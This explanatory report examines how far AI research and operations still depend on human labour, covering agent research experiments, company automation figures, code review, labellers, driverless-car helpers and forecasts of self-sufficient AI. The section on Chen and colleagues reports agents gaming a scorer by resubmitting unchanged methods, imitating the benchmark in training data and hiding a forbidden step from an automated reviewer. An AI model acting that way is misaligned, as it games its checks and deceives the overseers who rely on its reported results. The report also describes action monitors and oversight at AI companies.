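Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test research that has no such number. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so that an agent could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike its training examples.

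An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as referees would, giving them overall scores of 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, sent drafts to outside reviewing tools and produced finished documents. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a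 more readable rewrite.

The agents failed mainly in their judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' starting hypotheses, but the agents abandoned these after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Each agent could ask for a review from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. None of these reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again, although both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

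The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human referees later found, but made the serious ones hard to pick out among minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use its judgements to train AI to do better research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have seemed just as perceptive.

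To check whether the earlier failings came from the model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding software. Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes to the data, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and repeated most of the earlier failings.

The engineering result is the firmer of the two, because a single success shows that an agent can do something, whereas failure on two questions may reflect the choice of questions, the model or the instructions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. The referees knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting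 that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These caveats do not make the two papers good, since both broke the conference's page limit and one had no figures in its main text.

### Research with a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used the same model, Opus 4.8, on problems that do have a score to improve. Chen and Kirchner worked at Anthropic, Chen as a fellow. An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as deceiving people or abandoning the truth to agree with a user. The team chose ten of these failures and several public benchmarks for each.

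Five agents worked in parallel on the same failure for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model. The agents posted their results to a shared forum so that each could build on what the others had tried.

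Chen and colleagues scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect performance. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven progress. A method that closed 81% of the gap on two benchmarks but 1% on a third would score about 19%, compared with 54% under an ordinary average. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

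For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents also cost less, not counting the processors they train on. At the reported rate of about $4 an hour each, running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

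But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' best method was picked from about 150 after the program had scored them. The more methods are scored, the more luck tends to raise the top score. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best would still appear about eight points better than average. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents. It does show that agents can search through far more methods than people could try in the same time.

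A second comparison is better evidence on whether AI systems need human labour. The team started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The runs that started from human ideas did no better. This small test removed only one human contribution, the starting idea. People still chose the failures and the benchmarks for both sets of runs.

Monitors excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, or about 38, for cheating, but the number they missed is unknown. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance, some made training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

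Hidden mistakes would be a bigger problem in research without benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. The danger comes from tasks whose results are hard to judge, and Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided such tasks.

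Opus 4.8 did well in this experiment and badly in the previous one, so the difference in results is probably due mainly to the tasks. An agent whose attempts are scored can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that succeeds, but on an open question it has to recognise for itself that an idea is poor, which the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do.

### Running a shop for a year

A business has to keep making sensible decisions for much longer than the days a research project lasts. The start-up Andon Labs tests whether AI agents can do this by having them run a simulated vending machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs the machine for a simulated year, handling stock, prices, negotiations, daily fees and disruptions, and its result is averaged over five runs. The current version adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent.

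*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, describes a business test in which an AI agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 finished with more than $7,000. The "human baseline" of $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy would earn, not a human player's result, so it is better evidence that the models could improve than that humans would outperform them. According to the summary, the models lost money because they negotiated weakly, checked suppliers poorly and failed to sustain their strategies.

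In the simulation, the agent can stock the machine with a command, but a real machine needs a person to restock it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had installed seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms by that month. Agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and staff restocked the machines for a fee when an agent asked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop in its own office as a test of whether a model can work for days or weeks without human intervention, since models that can't are less useful to the economy.

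*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these trials led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year, and *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) also reports AI-run radio stations. Agents can evidently manage a small business for a long time, though investors' support can keep a badly run business open. These businesses still need physical labour, and an agent that expands from a vending machine to a café probably needs more of it.

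Agents that manage people's affairs also have to get things right repeatedly. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test from late 2026 that uses emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. Every agent did each task three times under identical conditions. The top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half the tasks. An average success rate can make an agent seem more dependable than it is, since an agent with a 79% chance of success on each attempt would succeed three times in a row only about half the time. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety requirement, which a check of the result alone would miss.

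### Training without new human data

All the agents in these experiments run on models trained on text people wrote. In a removal test, where everyone stops working, that text would still exist, as would the machines. AI needs people for data only if it can't keep improving without new material from them.

One well-known experiment suggested that language models couldn't rely on each other's output for training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train a second model, used that model's output to train a third, and so on. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

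Model collapse, as Shumailov and colleagues call it, happens mainly because a finite sample leaves things out, most often rare things. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in 1,000, and each model writes 1,000 sentences to train the next. The chance that the fact is missing from those sentences is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Once one generation has lost the fact, later generations cannot learn it. If the fact survives, it may by chance become more or less common, and the next sample may still miss it. After ten generations, about 84% of such facts have disappeared. Each model also distorts what it learned, because its design and training are imperfect, and the next model copies the distortions.

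The experiment's result depended on discarding the original data. When the same team kept a tenth of it in every generation, the decline was much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is 1/n of the total by generation n and contributes about 1/n² as much error as the first. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65, the total error stays below about 1.65 times that of the first generation, however many follow. Developers don't normally delete human text before they train a new model, so they can avoid the conditions that caused the decline in the original experiment.

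Mixing data prevents decline but doesn't explain how a model could surpass the people or systems it learned from. For that, something has to separate good output from bad. In games, the rules do this by determining who wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which therefore needed no human games and trained entirely by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

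Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked in a similar way. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek (2025) trained a language model by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it human solutions during that stage. Its success rate on a difficult school competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The model generated its own training material, but wrong answers received no reward, so its mistakes did not pass into the next round as they do in model collapse.

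People had still written the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), a model invented programming problems as well as solving them, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. The model was not rewarded for inventing problems it always or never solved, so it had to produce ones it solved only some of the time. It improved at both coding and mathematics without any human examples in this stage. But like DeepSeek's model, it began as a language model that had been trained on an enormous amount of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with only the rules.

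AI may also need fewer examples than developers have been using. In a further trial, Chen and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8 to avoid the ten failures. The agent used about 2,400 examples, a hundredth to a thousandth as many as published methods use for that stage of training, and the resulting model scored close to the released model on those failures. The early version had already been through most of its training.

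Together, these results suggest that AI can keep improving without new human data where its work can be checked easily and reliably. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that AI progress has sped up in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, but cautions that it may not have in other kinds of work. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a eulogy suits the family or whether a research question is worth a year's effort. For such tasks, developers still need either people's opinions or a model that predicts them well. People's opinions also change, so a collection of old ones would slowly go out of date.

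### Choosing the question and judging the answer

In all the experiments with agents, people decided what the agents worked on. Kirgis and colleagues gave them questions that specialists already thought worth months of effort, and Chen and colleagues checked every benchmark extensively before admitting it. An agent's success in answering a question doesn't show how much value came from a person choosing to ask it. In Garicano's model, firms pay to turn a vague need into a clear task, but an agent's benchmark score doesn't include that cost.

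Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours building a benchmark for a new kind of failure, and agents then do work that would have taken her another 400. Human hours fall from 440 to 40, a drop of 91%. But if agents can't build such benchmarks, the work still can't happen without her, because the agents would have nothing to improve. In an experiment that begins after she has built the benchmark, the agents will appear to succeed without help.

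Experiments can also exaggerate how much AI systems need human labour. Researchers hire referees and read logs because they want to judge every run, but a shop can serve customers without anyone grading it. Similarly, a failure may show only that the task, as arranged, suits people. A company that wanted to do without people could often reorganise the work into smaller parts that a computer could check.

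Researchers would have to measure need directly by giving the same question, budget and deadline to a team of people with agents and a team of agents alone. They would then compare the results, ideally after the agents-only team had had time to adapt. The 60 runs by Chen and colleagues made this comparison for the starting idea. The comparison in the study by Kirgis and colleagues was less even, because the original authors had worked for months and used far more computing than the agents. The agents' rejected papers did contain minor findings that interested those authors, so agents without people perhaps produced slightly more than nothing, which would be enough to meet Cotra's definition of adequacy.

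Researchers can test whether AI could also choose the questions and judge the answers. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are early results, and the staff were judging what would be useful to METR, which may be a narrow standard. But designing evaluations is the work that people did before all these experiments began. A model that did it well could help to test its successors, though at first METR's staff would still decide which of its tests to use.

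## How much human work AI companies and operators still use

Experimenters decide in advance how much human help an agent will get, while companies that use agents every day decide this under commercial pressure. AI developers have more reason than most to do without people, because they have the newest models and pay very high salaries, but they still employ a lot of people. Some do work that would stop without them, some only improve the result a little, and some are there because a law or company rule requires a person. Published figures for AI's share of the work rarely separate these cases.

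### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first version of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development done by its model, Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At the lowest level, AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic describes Claude as leading, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution without anyone's involvement.

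In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but no measured area had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Some human judgement could also be missing from the written records the ratings rely on. For example, a researcher may read an agent's proposal and reject it without leaving anything on Slack for a model to rate. If such a bias were steady, it would affect the 26% figure more than the rise since February.

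The index is a better measure of how much human time a task takes than of whether the task needs a person. Suppose a typical task used to take a researcher ten hours, and now takes five at AL3 and one at AL4. If 26 tasks in 100 are at AL4, 65 at AL3 and 9 unchanged, the hundred tasks take 441 hours of human work instead of 1,000. But even if every task were at AL4, the company would complete none of them if all the researchers left, because nobody would write the prompts.

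Reviewing AI agents' work after they have acted already takes very little human time at Anthropic. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any moment in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a human. If each took an hour to read, one or two full-time employees could handle them all.

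Anthropic has employees read the worst cases to catch agents doing harm. If those employees left, the agents would produce just as much, at least at first, so the employees score low on the removal test. But the test counts harm only if it reduces output, so a low score is a poor reason to dismiss them.

### Agents that wait for people

Anthropic has also studied how its staff spend their time. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, its agents began working more hours in total than its employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to give an instruction, make a decision or approve a step. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous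 autumn.

If employees always replied at once, the agents could finish the same work in a fifth of the time. The long waits show that the agents depend on replies, but not that replying takes much work. Because leaving an agent idle costs almost nothing, an employee can go to lunch during a session, which adds an hour to the total waiting time but no human labour.

The same study found that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires as engineers gave routine work to AI. Anthropic now relies more on people who already know enough to direct agents and check their work. Many of them learned this by doing the work that juniors no longer get, so the company will eventually have to train supervisors another way or build agents that need less supervision.

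OpenAI reports a similar pattern in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

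More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks and people intervened in 33 of those successes, the agents would have succeeded unaided at only 27. The share they could have completed unaided might be higher, because researchers may intervene to save time or because they have changed their minds. It might also be lower for research as a whole, since researchers can keep for themselves the tasks they don't trust an agent with.

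High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They may do the first two because agents aren't good enough at them. But OpenAI could still have people decide whether to release a system even if an agent would decide better.

OpenAI's best evidence that it needs less of some kinds of human work is that its researchers ask other teams for help less often. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also asked fewer questions on one of the main channels for getting technical help from other teams, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Researchers could still have asked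 a colleague, but more of them chose not to. This is better evidence than the number of hours agents run, since an agent can run for hours without anyone needing the result.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If the system did this well, it would take over some of the planning that people now do.

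### Why AI's share of code says little

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its products and systems by May 2026. That share doesn't show how much human labour is still needed. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions a processor can run, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers were still needed to decide what the programs should do.

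AI's share of code can also rise when people write as much as ever. If an engineer who writes 100 lines a day gets an agent that adds 400, AI's share goes from zero to 80%, though she still writes 100. The share also doesn't measure whether the extra lines are worth having. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but it was unclear how much of that was a real gain in productivity.

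The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company called an example of Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on that part, k is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. If an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and that part becomes eight times as fast, she finishes her work about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, she would finish only about 1.7 times as fast, because the rest of her work would take as long as before.

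Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap of this kind in the software market. They estimate that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article. With a 180% increase, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before. Releases may lag because people have to test the software and decide what to ship. But if much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing, more testers would make little difference. Downloads depend on how much software users want, and AI coding tools don't increase that.

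### Reviewing twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within twelve months with the help of AI. The officer measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can inspect before accepting it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

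| Measure | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that the company labels AI-authored | Almost none | About 90% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

AI did not cause all of the increase in output. When He and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI with their coworkers in the same months, they estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimated increase in older repositories was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

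People reviewed more changes than before, though a smaller share of the total. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, the number that received human review by about 2.4, and the number that received a written comment by about 1.7. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, and the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

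The company had in effect removed human reviewers from many of its code changes, and its standard measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have been adding little to those changes. He and his colleagues warn, however, that such measures miss faults that appear much later and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also can't rule out that people used AI for the safer changes.

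An approval without comment is especially hard to interpret. The reviewer may have read every line and found no fault, or may have clicked the button because the company wanted a human approval. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically after AI review, without waiting for a colleague. The new process shows what the company was willing to permit, but it is only indirect evidence of how good the AI reviewer was.

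The company still needed engineers to decide what to build, direct the agents and correct them, though its count of pull requests doesn't measure how much of its output depended on each of these tasks. Cost doesn't explain why it kept them. Spending on its main coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, but that was still far below an engineer's salary. If the agent could have done the whole job at that price, the company would have had a strong reason to let people go.

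Open-source projects show some of the same decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the repositories of 224 organisations with AI projects and measures the share of pull requests that someone other than the author formally reviewed. The share stayed near 80% for pull requests without traces of AI. It was lower for those with traces, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

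The share of changes that were reviewed fell below 30% among heavy users of automation ("fleet operators" in the paper). It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI-written changes were detectable in the paper's data, so AI can explain only part of the difference. These people may always have worked on projects with looser rules.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed, without explicit review, most pull requests that people made with AI. Developers who didn't own the code made about two-thirds of these requests, and projects approved them faster and with less scrutiny than requests from core members. One would expect outsiders' work to need more checking, so the lack of review is weak evidence that review had become unnecessary, and volunteers may not have had time to do it.

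### Whether AI research can speed itself up

More code and less review may not mean faster research. In November 2026, METR estimated how much AI had accelerated progress at Anthropic, after more than two months with access to the company's internal data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty.

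Those estimates give a rough idea of how much progress would slow without AI. If the earlier rate of progress was 1, AI added about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2, a loss of 38%. Removing the people would probably slow progress by far more, because Anthropic's researchers were using the models mainly as assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's research would therefore probably fall short of what Cotra calls parity.

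Outsiders can't check these estimates properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to protect information that might help competitors. METR's measure also relies on tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Even so, METR's estimate is more cautious than those of some Anthropic staff, who said in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

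Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In their basic model, people and AI improve algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to improve the algorithms again. Progress accelerates by itself if

s + r × c > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic improvement when algorithms are 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. It falls below 1 when good ideas get harder to find. The percentage gain in AI capability from 1% better algorithms is c, and the percentage gain in the pace of improvement from 1% more capable AI is r. With s = 0.5, c = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the total s + cr is 0.8, so growth slows. If AI became twice as helpful to research, r would be 1, the total would be 1.1, and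 growth would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that growth would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly fourfold increase needed. The 9% figure depends on how much faster engineers report working, so it may be too high if they overrate the help they get. But the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out it reaching 15% soon.

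Their result doesn't contradict METR's. AI can double the pace of research once without making it accelerate indefinitely, for example if it improves some algorithms and leaves others as they were. If a training run uses half its computing for each of two processes, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the run needs 55% of the original computing. Further work on the same process can save at most another 5 percentage points, so progress stalls until someone improves the other one.

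Passing the threshold would not mean that researchers were redundant, because Cunningham and colleagues hold the number of researchers constant in their test. A company with 1,000 researchers could have accelerating progress that would stop if they left. A company could also automate all its research and still slow down if new ideas became too hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues also note that even when AI can match human researchers at equal cost, companies may keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

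Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Most of that hiring happened before agents were doing much of the work, so it is limited evidence about what companies will want now. The totals also include salespeople and lawyers, whom a growing company may hire even if its research can run without people.

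### Labellers and expert graders

Before anyone uses a chatbot, people teach it what a good answer looks like. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts (Ouyang et al., 2022). A second model learned to predict their rankings, and then scored far more answers than the contractors could have read.

If all the contractors who supply preferences for training left, existing chatbots would keep working because their models have already been trained on those preferences. The quality of new models would gradually suffer, mainly on tasks whose results a computer can't check, so these workers matter more for improving AI than for running it.

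As chatbots learned to answer ordinary questions well, developers began to pay for more specialised knowledge. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. A language model applies the criteria, so the doctors don't have to read each new answer. Developers can also use criteria like these as rewards in training. Each graded answer may then require very little expert work, but new subjects and changes in medical practice still require experts.

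Headcounts can overstate the labour involved. Mercor, which recruits specialists to train AI, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour. That would buy about 17,600 hours of work a day, equivalent to about 2,200 people working eight hours each.

Demand also seems to be shifting from general workers to specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators while planning to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The company could more easily do without general annotators, perhaps because models could now do their work, but it evidently still thought specialists would improve its models. These changes don't show how much worse the models would be if xAI had hired no annotators or tutors at all.

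### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, uses remote workers to help its cars in unclear situations, such as when a lane may be closed. The car sends a question to a worker and continues to drive itself. The worker answers or suggests a route, and the car's software determines how to proceed.

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. To fill 70 posts day and night, with each person working 40 hours a week, Waymo would need about 300 employees, which is far fewer than the number of drivers 3,000 ordinary taxis would need.

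Waymo's former rival Cruise seemed to depend on people much more. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations staff for every car, and that these staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars got remote help 2–4% of the time. The 1.5 covered more kinds of worker than Waymo's 70, so the two companies' ratios can't be used to measure how much the technology has improved.

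The number of helpers is also a poor guide to what would happen without them. Suppose each car needs help once a day on average, at random times, and stops for good if nobody answers. After *t* days without helpers, the share still moving would be e^(−*t*), or about 37% after one day and 5% after three. If the cars needed help only once every ten days, about 74% would still be moving after three. A small staff can therefore be essential to a large fleet, and how long the fleet would keep running without them depends more on how often cars get stuck than on the ratio of workers to cars.

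In December 2025, a power cut darkened many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and some cars stood still in the road. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most of them didn't get stuck, but the few that did blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

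Better software could almost eliminate driverless cars' requests for help, but regulation can still keep people employed in the remote centres. California requires companies that test cars without a driver to keep a communication link with a remote operator.

Other jobs remain because the car lacks the hardware to do them. In early 2026, Waymo paid delivery drivers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers had left open, because its cars couldn't close their own doors and wouldn't drive off with one open. Closing a door takes a few seconds and no special knowledge. Waymo said its future vehicles would close their own doors.

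## Forecasts of when AI could do without people

Some forecasters expect AI companies to be able to do research without people as early as 2027, while others expect AI to depend on miners and electricians for another fifty years. Both could be right, because AI research needs far less physical labour than AI's supply chain does. A forecast date is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies which work machines must take over, and whether they must already be doing that work or only be capable of it.

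### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving. His median forecast was 50 years.

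These numbers make Lee look more sceptical about AI's thinking than he is. He had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expected it to have too few robots. The 10–20 years he allows for mass-producing a good prototype explain at most 20 of his 50 years. Most of the other 30 presumably reflect doubts about robots' motors and hands, so the disagreement is still about capability, but mostly physical capability.

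For her date, Cotra assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI becomes much more intelligent. She also allows some chance that microscopic self-copying machines would make robots unnecessary. Lee expects less from such machines, so her date would probably be earlier than his even if they agreed about robots.

### The spacing of Cotra's milestones

Cotra applies three thresholds (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to AI research and then to AI production, which gives six milestones. She expects research adequacy within a couple of years, if AI hasn't reached it already, and research parity a couple of years later. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expects research supremacy within another year. The three production milestones would follow.

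In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives Cotra's medians as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. His own are early 2031 and late 2034, though his second milestone is harder because it also covers winning wars. An industry in which machines alone could produce more than people alone would probably be self-sufficient, so Cotra's mid-2032 median for production parity is a stronger claim than her earlier statement that self-sufficiency was more likely than not by 2036.

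Greenblatt warns that the gap between two medians overstates how long the step between them is likely to take. Suppose each of two stages is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, regardless of the other. The median for each stage is two years, but the median for finishing both is ten, because there is a better-than-even chance that at least one takes nine. Subtracting the first stage's median from the median for finishing both gives eight years for the second stage, even though its own median is two.

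Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for AI that beats the top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects the step from the first to the second to take about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035. Cotra told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that AI would probably surpass the best experts at remote work in the early 2030s. She said such AI could use human labour to build robots, and might be doing all the work of making more AI within a year or two.

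### Every task and every occupation

Surveys collect the views of many more people but give them less information on which to base their answers. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about two kinds of full automation. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" as the point when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to consider what is feasible, not what is adopted, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

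*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation by 2116. The dates differ even though occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports a gap between the two forecasts in the first survey.

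| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts calculates these years by fitting a curve to each researcher's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year when the average reaches 50%. The result is not the median of the researchers' answers. If three researchers gave an event a 90%, 40% and 20% chance of happening by 2047, the average would be 50%, although two of the three thought it unlikely by then.

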